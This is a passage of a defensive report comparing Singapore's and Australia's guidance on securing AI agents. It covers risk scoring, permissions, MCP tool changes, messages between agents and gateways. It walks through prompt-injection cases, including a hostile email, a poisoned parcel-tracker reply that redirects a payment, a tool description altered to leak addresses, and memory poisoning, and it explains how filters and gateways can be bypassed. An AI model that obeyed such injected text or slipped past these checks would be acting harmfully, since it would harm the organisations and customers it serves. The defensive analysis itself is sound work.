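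The government's own examples contain such a difference. Khoo and colleagues also score prompt injection through malicious websites, for their Researcher agent. They don't multiply their scores, but doing so makes the comparison easier:

| Threat | Source of the scores | Impact | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection from the web, VibeCoder, before controls | CSA | 4 | 3 | 12 |
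| The same threat after controls | CSA | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Injection from the web, Researcher | Khoo and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Deleted or overwritten database, Vibe Coder | Khoo and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A research agent probably reads more web pages than a coding agent, which might explain part of the gap between the likelihood scores of 3 and 5. But Khoo and colleagues gave a 5 because the attack has worked in several real cases and the attacker needs no access to the system. Both reasons also apply to VibeCoder. With a likelihood of 5, CSA's example would start with a risk score of 20 instead of 12.

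### Onboarder and ScamSeer

CSA's other two examples are less autonomous, but they work in finance, where mistakes are expensive. Onboarder, at level 1, takes on new clients for a financial institution, and ScamSeer, at level 2, detects fraud.

| System | Level | What the owner can map before the system runs | A likely source of untrusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarder | 1 | The single path that every application follows | Documents from applicants |
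| ScamSeer | 2 | Every path, though not which one a given case will take | Messages and payment details written by fraudsters |
| VibeCoder | 3 | The tools and data sources, but not every path between them | The user's request and the web |

An onboarding system has to accept documents from people the institution does not yet know. Suppose it reads an applicant's papers, extracts the name and address, checks them against a list of sanctioned people and prepares a decision for the staff. An applicant could hide an instruction in a scanned document telling the model to report that every check was clear. The taint from that document spreads from the first step to the last, but the designer has only one path to examine. The designer could have ordinary software compare the name with the sanctions list and send the result straight to the staff, so that no model can change it. An applicant could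 still try to make the model extract the wrong name, so the institution would need a separate check on that.

A system like this can do harm despite its low autonomy. If the trick works, the institution may open an account for a criminal, and its files contain the identity documents of all its other clients, so the impact could easily be as high as VibeCoder's. The likelihood is easier for the institution to estimate, because the steps always occur in the same order and its security team can test every step in that order.

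A fraud detection system has to read what fraudsters write, so its owner can't protect it by admitting only trusted sources. Suppose the model first decides whether a payment looks suspicious, then whether to check the customer's earlier payments, and then whether to hold the money or release it. With two options at each decision, there are at most eight paths, and the owner can look for any on which the payer's text influences the final decision. If there is one, the owner could give that decision to a fixed rule or a member of staff. A fraudster might still mislead the model at the first decision so that the case never reaches the last one, and the owner could find this weakness by examining the same paths.

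For VibeCoder, the owner can map a typical round of steps, as in the seven-step table, but the agent may not follow it. The map shows the owner which tools need protection, though the owner may have missed some routes to them. Only the vendor can draw the map properly, because customers cannot see inside the product.

### Filters that take a 12 to an 8 or to a 4

In the score tables of CSA's worked examples, controls lower the likelihood of a threat but never its impact. VibeCoder's impact score, for example, is 4 both before and after the controls.

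This restriction is strange for an agent. Least privilege is usually recommended because it limits what an attacker can do after a successful injection, which reduces impact. Khoo and colleagues say explicitly that a control may reduce either impact or likelihood. In their Vibe Coder example, they rate the impact of losing a database at only 3, partly because the application runs in a staging environment and never goes live.

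It also matters in practice because an owner can usually be more certain about the limits on an agent than about the success rate of a filter. Suppose VibeCoder's vendor can choose either a filter, which it expects to lower the likelihood from 3 to 2, or a closed test environment without real customer data, which would lower the impact from 4 to 2. The filter gives a risk of 4 × 2 = 8, and the closed environment gives 2 × 3 = 6. If the vendor has misjudged the attackers and the true likelihood is 5 under either plan, the risk rises to 20 with the filter but only to 10 with the closed environment.

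A filter can perform much worse against a determined attacker than it did in the assessment. If it stops 90 per cent of attempts and the attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that it stops all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the attacker has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The organisation has to decide which period it is assessing before it scores anything, because an owner might consider an attack unlikely to succeed in a single attempt but likely to succeed over a month of attempts.

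CSA gives no measurements to support the reductions in its risk scores. In the worked examples, similar filters take one injection risk from 12 to 8 and another from 12 to 4. Since the impact stays the same and the scores are whole numbers, both threats must have an impact of 4, and the filters must lower the likelihood from 3 to 2 in the first case and from 3 to 1 in the second. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a narrower range of inputs in one system, but no test result shows that one filter is more effective. An organisation that accepts scores up to 6 would approve the second system and send the first back for more work.

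GovTech's framework can't supply the missing evidence. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical methods for validating the risks and controls to future work. They expect significant residual risk even after an owner applies several controls, and warn that filters trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones. Later tests show more clearly what such filters can do, but an owner following CSA's method has to turn that evidence into a whole number between 1 and 5.

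Multiplying likelihood by impact makes the results look more exact than the scores behind them. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high. A rare disaster with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 scores 10, the same as a minor fault with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 5, although the disaster might destroy an organisation that could survive the fault every week.

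GovTech's alternative has a worse problem with rare disasters. An organisation sets minimum scores for impact and likelihood instead of multiplying the two, and deals only with risks that reach both minimums. The imaginary company that uses Researcher requires an impact of at least 3 and a likelihood of at least 4. It keeps 10 of the 38 risks and has to adopt or adapt 17 controls for them. It would drop a threat with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3, whose product is 15, but keep one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, whose product is 12. It would also drop injection from the web if it used CSA's likelihood of 3 for that threat instead of its own 5.

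CSA's formula leaves out the autonomy level, which is mostly correct because the level measures predictability, not harm. But Onboarder's owner can estimate likelihood by testing one path, while VibeCoder's owner can test only a small sample of its possible paths. A likelihood score of 3 is therefore much less certain for VibeCoder than for Onboarder, and it would be better to record a range than the single number both owners write down. If the likelihood of the web injection after controls could be anything from 2 to 4, the residual risk is between 8 and 16.

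Khoo and colleagues note that some risks arise when two or more capabilities interact, as they did in the GitHub agent that leaked a private repository. Scoring threats one at a time can also miss these risks. An owner is more likely to find them by tracing the data from one capability to the next than by only adding up the scores.

The map is therefore the more reliable part of CSA's method. It shows an owner where text from outsiders enters the system, which tools that text can reach and where a person could still stop it, regardless of whether the likelihood is scored 2 or 3. The scores help an owner decide which threats to work on first, provided that the same people assign them in the same way. A bank that disagrees with every score CSA gives Onboarder can still map its own system and find where an applicant's document first influences a tool that opens accounts.

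## Which controls does Singapore recommend for an agent's permissions, tools and messages?

After mapping the agent's workflow, the owner can choose controls for it. The addendum lists 21, for use alongside the 51 in the 2024 Companion Guide. CSA arranges them by lifecycle stage and labels each with the role responsible, the threat it addresses, and the component or capability it concerns. Developers can therefore look up the tasks that fall to them, and the owner of an agent that can run code can look up the controls for that capability.

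Owners start with the baseline controls, which suit any agentic system, and add the controls for each capability on their list. An agent that only searches company documents needs few additions. If the owner later lets it run code, it needs a closed environment for that code. Removing a capability the agent doesn't use avoids the need for these extra controls and eliminates a way to attack the agent.

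### The threats behind the controls

The threat labels come from OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of ways agents can be attacked or go wrong. OWASP first published it on 17 February 2025, and the addendum uses 15 of its threats. Seven of them matter most for permissions, tools and messages. The examples in the table involve an invented furniture shop whose support agent answers customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds.

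| Threat | What happens | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | An attacker tricks the agent into abusing a tool it has permission to use | An email persuades the agent to refund a sofa that arrived safely |
| Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions | The agent has inherited a manager's access and can open staff records |
| Identity spoofing | An attacker poses as an agent or user, or steals an agent's identity | A thief uses the agent's key to call the refund service directly |
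| Unexpected code execution | An attacker gets the agent to run malicious code | An attached spreadsheet leads the agent to run a hostile script |
| Communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents | Someone changes the amount of a refund on its way to another agent |
| Human attacks on multi-agent systems | An attacker exploits the trust between agents | The support agent asks a second agent for records it cannot open itself |
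| Untraceability | Nobody can establish who or what caused an action | The bank statement shows only "support account" |

Version 1.1 of OWASP's list, from December 2025, has 17 threats, but CSA's addendum, published six months later, has the original 15. The two additions are attacks on flaws in protocols such as MCP and A2A, and supply chain compromise, in which a harmful component gets into the agent. Version 1.1's table includes the supply chain threat, although an earlier passage still explains why OWASP has not introduced one. The addendum has advice on both protocols and the 2024 guidelines cover the supply chain, which makes the omission less serious. But an owner who chooses controls only by their threat labels could overlook both subjects.

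For their periodic reviews, CSA also points owners to the Top 10 risks for agentic applications, a newer and shorter list. OWASP (2025) compiled it with more than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology providers.

### One refund, from request to result

In this invented example, Mei, who works at the shop, asks the support agent to refund the $40 delivery fee on order 1182. The model generates a request that specifies the refund tool, the order and the amount. The table shows where CSA's recommended controls would apply.

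| Point in the call | Control | What it means for this refund |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | A separate identity for each agent | The agent has an account of its own and doesn't use Mei's login |
| When the agent needs access | A short-lived, narrowly scoped credential | A pass for refunds on order 1182 that expires after ten minutes |
| When text reaches the model | Input checks | A filter examines the customer's email |
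| When the request leaves the agent | A permission check on every request | Software checks that this agent, working for Mei, may refund $40 |
| When the tool runs | Approved commands and network destinations, with code in a sandbox | The tool can contact the payment service and nothing else |
| When the result comes back | Output checks | Software removes the customer's card number |
| Throughout | A traceable log | One reference number links the payment to Mei's request |

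#### Identity and credentials

Letting an agent use a worker's login, or an account that several programs already share, is the easiest way to set it up but causes problems later. If three agents share an account and one misbehaves, the shop cannot cut off that agent without stopping the other two, and its records won't show which of them made a payment. OWASP calls the accounts and keys of machines "non-human identities" and warns that they may lack the session-based oversight that applies to people. For example, a key may keep working all night, after an employee's login session would have ended.

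A credential is whatever the agent presents to get access, such as a password, a key or a temporary token. Its lifetime and scope determine how much a thief can do with it. If a stolen key allows one $100 refund every minute and the shop notices after three days, the loss could reach 3 × 24 × 60 × $100 = $432,000. A token with the same permissions that expires after ten minutes limits the loss to about $1,000, and a token that can only refund the $40 delivery fee on order 1182 limits it to $40.

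These figures assume that the thief has the token but cannot get another. An attacker who controls the agent can wait for the next token, so a token needs a narrow scope even if its lifetime is short.

OWASP points out that someone who steals an agent's permanent identity can call services directly, bypassing the conversation and its guardrails. A filter on incoming emails cannot detect such an attack. The software around the model should therefore hold the credential and attach it to each request, so that the model never receives the credential in its text and an attacker cannot make the model reveal it.

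#### Permission checks

The agent's own identity doesn't settle what it may do for a particular person. To avoid creating a confused deputy, OWASP advises owners to limit the agent's rights and also check whether the person behind the request has permission. In effect, the agent gets only the rights that it and the user both have:

| Action | Agent's own limit | Mei's limit | Limit when the agent works for Mei |
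|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | All orders | Her region | Her region |
| Issue refunds | Up to $100 | Up to $50 | Up to $50 |
| Change delivery addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open staff records | No | Her own | None |

The task can narrow the rights further. The agent should be able to perform only actions that both it and the user are allowed to take and that the task requires. Refunding $40 doesn't require changing the delivery address, so the agent also shouldn't be able to do that during this task, even though both it and Mei normally can.

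Software outside the model should make this check for every request. A check at the start of the session isn't enough, because the agent makes a new plan each time it reads something, including the customer's email. The software compares the agent, user, action and amount with fixed rules. It doesn't interpret the email, so persuasive wording has no effect on the check.

Even a perfect permission check does not prevent tool misuse, because the attacker stays within the agent's permissions. If customers falsely claim that their parcels never arrived, each $50 refund passes the check, but 200 of them cost the shop $10,000. OWASP recommends limiting how often an agent can use a tool and monitoring the pattern of use. The shop could also cap refunds at $500 a day, which would stop the agent after ten refunds of $50.

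#### Approved lists and sandboxes

The support agent sometimes has to write a short script, for example to calculate a partial refund on a damaged set of chairs. A script can do far more than arithmetic, so CSA recommends controls on what it can run and where it can connect.

An allowlist names the permitted commands and network destinations, and the software refuses everything else. This is safer than listing what is forbidden, because an attacker could then use any dangerous command the owner forgot to list. But an entry can allow more than the owner intended. On many systems, a common command for finding files can also start other programs, so approving it may in effect approve them all. Approved network destinations can be misused too. SearchLeak sent stolen text out through Bing, an approved site. Owners therefore need to know what each entry allows, and to approve only particular uses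 of a command that is too powerful to approve as a whole.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits the files, connections, memory and running time available to a program. The shop's sandbox might contain only the chair prices, with no network access and a five-second time limit. A hostile script could still read the prices, but it could not send them anywhere. If someone copies the customer database password into the sandbox and opens a connection to that database, most of the protection is gone.

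The script has to return a number from the sandbox to be useful, and a hostile script could return $4,000 instead of $40. The permission check would refuse that amount, which is a good reason to keep the check even for code that runs in isolation. OWASP also advises flagging generated code for manual review if it would run with elevated privileges.

#### Checks on inputs and outputs

"Input and output checks" covers two techniques that differ greatly in reliability. One checks values against rules, such as requiring that the order exists, the amount is a positive number, and the refund does not exceed what the customer paid. If the rules are right, this check gives the correct answer every time. The other searches text for signs of an attack, for instance by having a second model judge whether an email contains hidden instructions. That judgement is an estimate, and an attacker can keep rewording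 the email until it passes.

The result of every tool call also needs a check before it reaches the model, even when the result is a request for more information. Under the 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool's server can respond to a call with such a request, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the answer. In an example from the protocol's documentation, the server requests the name of a GitHub account. A hostile server could request something more sensitive in the same way, so the owner should decide in advance what the software may disclose.

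Text that the agent saves to memory also needs checking. OWASP describes an attack on an AI travel agent in which the attacker repeats a false pricing rule until the agent stores it. The agent then registers chartered flights as free and lets people book them without paying. Each message might look harmless to a filter. A value check would be more useful, because the booking software could look up the price in the airline's records instead of relying on the agent's memory.

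#### A log that connects the steps

A traceable log gives Mei's request a reference number and attaches it to every model call, permission check and tool call that follows. An investigator can then start from a suspicious payment and work back to the email that led to it. An ordinary payment log might show that the support account refunded $40 at 10:42, but it won't show who asked for the refund, what the agent had read beforehand or why it chose that order.

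OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter. In its response to the draft addendum, CrowdStrike urged CSA to go further and tell organisations to treat agents' activity logs as security telemetry, the data that a security team monitors for signs of an attack. It also suggested that CSA give examples of useful log fields. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this advice, but the suggestion about fields is good because two suppliers may both provide "a full log" when only one records which user the agent was working for.

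The July revision of MCP makes some of this easier by documenting a common way to pass a trace reference between systems. If every supplier uses it, the shop can follow a request from its own agent into a supplier's tool, but logging the request does not stop the payment.

### Tools that change after approval

An ordinary program's functions change when someone installs an update, but an agent that uses MCP can receive its tools while running, when its software fetches the current list from a server.

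The shop's payment provider keeps its tools on its own server. If it adds a tool for issuing store credit, the agent can use it the same afternoon, and nobody at the shop has to write any code. But the provider or an intruder can also change a tool there after the shop has approved it.

For example, the shop approves a currency converter on Monday. On Thursday, someone adds a sentence to its description telling models to put the customer's home address in the "notes" field. The converter still returns the correct exchange rate, so Mei notices nothing, but the agent now sends an address to the server with every conversion. Other changes are harder to detect:

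| What changes | Can the shop detect it from the tool list? | Protection that doesn't depend on detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| The server offers a new tool | Yes | The software refuses tools that nobody has approved |
| The server rewords a description | Yes, by comparing it with the approved copy | The agent has no access to data the tool doesn't need |
| The provider alters the code behind the same description | No | The tool's credential allows very little |
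| The tool returns hostile text | No | The software checks permissions again before the next call |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server notify an agent's software when its list of tools changes. Since the protocol's July revision, which appeared six weeks after the addendum, the software has to opt in to these notices. Under the protocol, a server that offers the notices "should" send them, which is weaker than "must", and a malicious server could withhold them anyway. If the provider changes only the code behind a tool, the list stays the same, so the server has no change to report.

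The revision also requires each tool list to carry a lifetime, which is how long the software can reuse a saved copy. With a lifetime of one hour, a description that changes ten minutes after the software fetches it might not reach the model for another 50 minutes. This delay gives little protection, because any new code on the server takes effect at once while the model still has the old, approved description.

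Two smaller changes make tool lists easier to compare. Servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, and the list no longer varies between connections. The shop can save the approved list, have software compare each new list with it, and suspend any tool whose entry has changed until someone has reviewed it.

The revision also removes MCP's built-in sessions, which let a server store information about a connection. A server that needs to keep track of something, such as a half-finished refund, now gives the agent a reference to it, and the agent returns the reference as an ordinary input to the next call. The model fills in those inputs, so an attacker could use an email to try to make it supply the reference to another customer's refund. The server therefore has to check that each reference belongs to the person making the request. In September, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*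 (Granados, 2026) still described the July revision as the latest version, so an organisation that set up its agents from the addendum in June should review these connections.

Labels on tools need similar caution. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that a server can label its own tools, for example as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside their local environment, and calls these labels hints. If the shop lets its agent use any "read-only" tool without approval, a dishonest provider can put that label on a tool that deletes files. The previous version of the Model Context Protocol specification (2025) tells developers to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, so whoever builds or runs the agent has to enforce them.

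Most of CSA's recommendations are useful here because they apply to the call itself and don't rely on the tool's description. A permission check on every request still works after the currency converter changes, and a narrow credential limits what the altered converter can reach. The approved list of network destinations helps less because the converter's server is already on it. CSA's 2024 advice to use trusted sources and manage the risks of updates also applies if the owner treats a changed tool as an update, even though nobody at the organisation installed anything.

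### Messages from one agent to another

For messages between agents under A2A, the addendum recommends authentication, message integrity and limits on delegation.

Imagine that the shop moves refunds to a separate payments agent. The support agent now sends it a message asking for a $40 refund on order 1182. Authentication shows the payments agent who sent the message, and message integrity shows that nobody has changed $40 to $400 on the way. A digital signature can do both:

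1. The support agent's software calculates a short fingerprint of the message. Changing even one character would produce a different fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a private key that only it holds.
3. The payments agent's software calculates the fingerprint again from the message it received.
4. It uses the support agent's public key to check that the signature matches. If the amount has changed, the check fails.

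An attacker who cannot alter the message may still copy it. If the attacker sent a hundred copies of a genuine $40 request, each would have a valid signature, and the shop would pay out $4,000. Each message therefore needs a unique number and an expiry time, and the payments agent has to refuse any message whose number it has already received.

Delegation is harder to control. The shop created a separate payments agent because the support agent should not be able to issue refunds, so a rule that no agent can pass on rights it doesn't have would stop the support agent from even requesting one. OWASP suggests blocking the delegation of privileges between agents except in workflows that someone has explicitly authorised beforehand. The payments agent could accept only one kind of request from the support agent, a refund on an existing order, and apply Mei's $50 limit to it. The message would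 have to include Mei's identity. Otherwise, the payments agent could tell only that the request came from a trusted agent, and anyone who could manipulate the support agent could use the payments agent's rights.

The owner should also limit how far agents can pass a task on. If every agent can pass work to three others and the chain can be four levels long, a single request can involve 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further agents. With a limit of one level, it can involve three. A shorter chain also makes it easier to trace a bad instruction to its source.

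None of this protects the payments agent if a hostile email has manipulated the support agent, because the support agent's message would still come from the right sender, unaltered and properly signed. OWASP notes that no cryptographic method can yet attest to an LLM's integrity, and recommends controlled hosting, regular testing and monitoring instead. For critical decisions, it also recommends requiring several agents to agree. This helps if an attacker has compromised one of them, but much less if they all run the same model and read the same email, because whatever manipulated one is likely to manipulate the others.

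### A central checkpoint for large organisations

CSA describes a central enforcement point as an option for large organisations. Agents send all their tool requests through one gateway instead of connecting directly to each tool. The gateway checks the identity and permissions behind each request and records the result.

CSA is right to make the gateway optional, because its benefit depends mostly on how many agents and tools an organisation has. A bank with 40 agents that each use the same 25 tools has 40 × 25 = 1,000 connections to configure and check. With a gateway it has 65, one for each agent and one for each tool. A small firm with one agent and three tools would go from three connections to four, and would also have to maintain the gateway.

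A gateway also lets a security team act quickly. CrowdStrike's response to the draft describes sending logs to the team's monitoring system and letting the organisation revoke an agent's access when something unusual happens. CrowdStrike notes that the checkpoint can take several forms, including a central gateway and a layer built on MCP. It also notes that the checkpoint sits both between people and agents and between agents and their tools.

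The July revision of MCP suits this design. Requests sent over the web must now carry a header stating the method and name involved, so a gateway can apply the rule for the refund tool without reading the whole request. The gateway must still check that the header matches the rest of the request, and the specification defines an error for mismatches.

Concentrating the checks in one place creates risks. If the gateway fails, every agent stops or, if the system is poorly designed, continues without checks. An intruder who takes over the gateway may gain access to all the tools behind it. The gateway also can't check requests that don't pass through it. MCP lets an agent start a tool as a program on the same computer, and a request to such a tool may never cross the network. Unless the organisation blocks these routes or controls them separately, its agents can bypass the gateway without anyone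 intending it.

### Limits, filters and instructions

CSA's labels show an owner when to apply a control, who should do it and which threat it concerns. They don't distinguish controls that limit what an agent can do from those that try to detect hostile text or ask the model to behave. Owners can make this distinction themselves by imagining that an attacker already decides every word the model generates:

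| Type of control | Examples | Effect if the attacker controls the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Limits actions | Narrow credentials, permission checks, approved lists, sandboxes, fixed limits on values | Still works if it runs outside the model and the owner has set it correctly |
| Detects a problem | Filters on text, monitoring of logs, a second model that reviews the first | May work, but the attacker can try different wording or act more slowly |
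| Asks the model to behave | Standing instructions, self-reflection | Fails |

Some controls combine these types. A circuit-breaker, which halts an agent automatically, is a firm limit but may depend on a detector to trigger it. Human approval is a firm limit only if the approver can see and understand what the agent is about to do.

The difference matters when an owner decides which controls to add first. Suppose a hostile email tells the support agent to send the shop's customer list to an outside address. One shop relies on a filter for suspicious emails and a standing instruction never to share customer data. If the filter misses the email and the model follows it, the agent sends out the whole list. Another shop lets the agent read only the order it is working on and connect only to the shop's own services. There, the same email could expose at most one customer's details, and the attacker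 would still have to get them out through one of those services.

Limits are less useful when the harmful action looks like a legitimate one. Both shops could pay a $50 refund to a customer who lies about a missing parcel, and no permission check can identify the lie. Detection works better here, because the shop can look for customers who make unusually many claims or for a sudden rise in refunds. A second model could also review the agent's decisions, as OWASP suggests for agents that drift from their goals, but if it reads the customer's email, the same lie may mislead it.

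Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month and 900 are for $50 or less, a $50 limit leaves staff with 100 to process. A $20 limit might leave them with 400, and the shop would have to compare the cost of that work with the fraud the lower limit prevents.

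## What does Australia advise organisations that want to use agents?

ASD had advised organisations on AI for more than two years before it issued guidance on agents. In January 2024 it released a guide for medium-sized and large organisations (ASD, *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence*, 2024). It then worked with the US National Security Agency and other partners on *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) and *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which covers the data that organisations use to train and run AI. *ASD flags AI supply chain risks for Australian businesses* (San Jose, 2025) reported on another guide in October 2025, about the risks AI brings into an organisation's supply chain.

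*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* followed on 1 May 2026. ASD's ACSC wrote the 30-page paper with agencies in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These countries and Australia form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the paper is the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agents, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

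The agencies sort the risks of agents into five kinds. Behaviour risks are those of an agent doing harm in ways nobody intended, sometimes with no attacker involved. The other four concern an agent's privileges, its design and configuration, the structure of the whole system, and the difficulty of working out who or what is accountable for an action.

### A procurement agent with too much access

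ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate privilege risks with the example of an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents come to rely on its decisions. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

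The agencies don't specify the tool, so suppose it tracks parcels. The attacker changes it to return a delivery date followed by a note that supplier 77 has a new bank account and an overdue invoice. The parcel tracker has no access to payments, but the agent that reads its answer does. The log might look like this:

| Time | Identity | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Procurement agent | Check delivery of order 912 | Completed |
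| 14:02 | Procurement agent | Change bank details of supplier 77 | Allowed |
| 14:03 | Procurement agent | Pay supplier 77 $48,000 | Allowed |

Every entry in the log is accurate. None shows a failed login or an unfamiliar user, and a procurement agent with these permissions might change bank details as part of its normal work. An investigator would need to see the text the parcel tracker returned at 14:02, which the log doesn't include.

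The agencies say the attacker inherits the agent's privileges, which could happen in two ways. In the parcel example, the attacker uses hostile text to make the agent misuse its privileges, which makes the agent a "confused deputy". The second way arises in systems that pass the agent's own credential to each tool, because an attacker who controls a tool can copy the credential and use it directly. Having the agent's software ask a manager to approve large payments stops only the first attack. An attacker with the credential can bypass the agent, so the payment system itself has to enforce the approval.

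The agencies also recommend checking permissions at every request. That check alone wouldn't have prevented this payment, because the agent had permission to make it. The organisation would have had to remove that permission. A procurement agent can compare quotes and draft orders without permission to edit a supplier's bank details.

### Old permissions, runaway tasks and logs nobody can read

Design and configuration risks come from decisions that people make before an attack. In the agencies' example, an organisation adds another company's scheduling component to a customer support agent without properly reviewing its privileges. The system checks permissions at start-up and saves the results. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on those saved results, even for account functions that need a new check each time. If the security team withdraws the component's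 access, the old permission still works until the system restarts. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Structural risks are harder to trace to one bad decision. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which closely connected agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks. A small flaw makes them replan repeatedly and hand each other unclear subtasks. If each unclear subtask led to two more, a single task would lead to 1,024 subtasks in the tenth round. The system runs short of resources, and some agents produce invented results that others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which feeds instructions back into the system and eventually exposes confidential documents.

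An attacker can also cause the overload deliberately, which is known as a sponge attack. Attackers can also use "squatting", publishing a malicious tool or agent under a name close to that of a legitimate one. The agencies' scenarios mostly take place inside one organisation, but agents increasingly deal with agents belonging to customers and suppliers. The Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, a study by the Gradient Institute, examines these interactions, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

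Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If several agents share a payment approval, each may have handled only part of the case, and investigators may be unable to tell which one caused a mistake. Running the task again may not help, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Logs help only if someone can find the relevant entries. An agent that performs 2,000 tasks a day with 30 steps each produces 60,000 log entries, which would take a person about 167 hours to read at ten seconds each.

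The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are often repetitive and badly structured. They still recommend recording tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and decisions, which makes the logs longer. To make the logs manageable, they recommend combining automated analysis with human review. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance what the software should look for, such as a change of bank details minutes before a payment.

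### Recommendations from design to operation

ASD's ACSC and its partners arrange their recommendations in four stages and state who should read each:

| Stage | Mainly for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent; fixed limits on planning; points where a person can step in |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Tests in a sandbox; red-teaming; approved versions of tools; a way to return to an earlier version |
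| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Limited access at first; stopping when uncertain; agents that cannot write to the logs |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Continuous monitoring; human approval of high-impact actions; temporary credentials for privileged actions |

An organisation that buys an agent can use the advice for the first two stages to decide what to ask the vendor. For example, it can't train the agent in a simulated environment, but it can ask whether the vendor did.

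The agencies recommend a trusted registry of agents and their keys. The system refuses access to any agent or key not in the registry, and the operator regularly compares the registry with the agents actually running. If the registry lists 40 agents and the check finds 43, the three extra agents lose access until someone accounts for them. This also partly makes up for the guide's lack of a stage for retiring agents.

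Another recommendation is to separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the procurement case, a reader could handle suppliers' messages and tool results with no access to payments. An actuator could pay invoices but accept only an order number and an amount as input. The hostile note would then reach the reader, which cannot pay anyone. The reader could still pass on a false amount, so the actuator would have to check it against the order.

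The agencies advise having several agents agree on any action with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve any action with high stakes. As with the furniture shop's agents, agreement means less if they all run the same model. If three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of bad payments and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand (0.1³), but the figure could stay at one in ten if the same wording fools them all. The agencies sensibly insist that designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could try to convince it that a $48,000 payment was routine.

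The technical advice is weaker in two places. The agencies recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, to ensure "non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny a message. It doesn't ensure this, because both ends hold the keys that protect the messages, so an outsider can't use a recording of the connection to prove which end wrote a given message. Digital signatures can provide that proof, and elsewhere in the guide the agencies recommend signing commands. They also want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code. This detects tampering with the software, but the procurement agent would pass the test while paying the attacker, because a hostile note changes only what the model reads.

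The agencies don't rank their recommendations or give organisations a way to narrow them down, as Singapore does with its list of capabilities. They tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but provide no scale, so a small company could spend months on anomaly detection and trust scores while its agent still has access to every inbox.

### The September additions to Australia's security manual

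ASD has since added some of this advice to its Information Security Manual as separate controls that an auditor could check. ASD's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) describes the manual as a framework for protecting computer systems that represents the agency's "considered advice". The manual is mainly for security chiefs and IT managers.

The manual already included controls on AI. ASD's *December 2025 changes* (2025) added detailed permissions for AI applications, query rate limits, and checks on where models and training data come from. A principle in ASD's *March 2026 changes* (2026) makes the board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision.

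ASD's *September 2026 changes* (2026) added the controls specific to agents. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of staff and other agents, and a register should record its owner, purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and data sources. It should have only the tools it needs. When it uses a tool, its permissions should not exceed what both the user and the task allow. This rule limited the furniture shop's agent to Mei's $50. The organisation should log every tool call centrally, and a person should approve sensitive or high-impact actions beforehand. An auditor can ask to see the register, but would find it much harder to judge whether a company had followed the May advice to increase autonomy gradually.

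Under one of the new controls, outside content should remain untrusted even after the agent has processed it, which is the principle behind taint tracing. But ASD also says that organisations should prevent such content from overriding the system's instructions, and no one can guarantee that when a model reads both. The agency seems to know this. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that it urged controls in the harness instead. ASD uses "harness" to mean the software around a model that handles planning, tool use, checks on output and coordination between agents. That software can enforce permissions and approvals regardless of what the model has read.

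In the May guide, the agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks. ASD plans to retire one such framework, its Essential Eight set of baseline security measures, and an ASD official said agents could get their own chapter in the replacement, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. The official cited prompt injection and the identity needs of non-human users as reasons.

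### Prerequisites in Appendix A

The appendix to the May guide lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces an agent. Most of it is ordinary security work:

- Access: strong authentication, least privilege, and credentials that expire when a job ends. If a subtask needs extra rights, the organisation grants them for that subtask and then withdraws them.
- Construction: a sandboxed environment with encryption and rate limits, and messages that the receiver can check for tampering and old copies.
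- Suppliers: a process for managing the risks of other companies' components.
- Preparation: threat modelling, and an incident response plan that the organisation tests regularly.

ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest zero trust as a framework for some of this. A zero trust system gives no special treatment to requests from inside the organisation's network, so the procurement agent would have to show that it is authorised to take each action. An organisation without these basics would have trouble securing an agent or even a payroll system, so the list is useful even to one that decides against agents.

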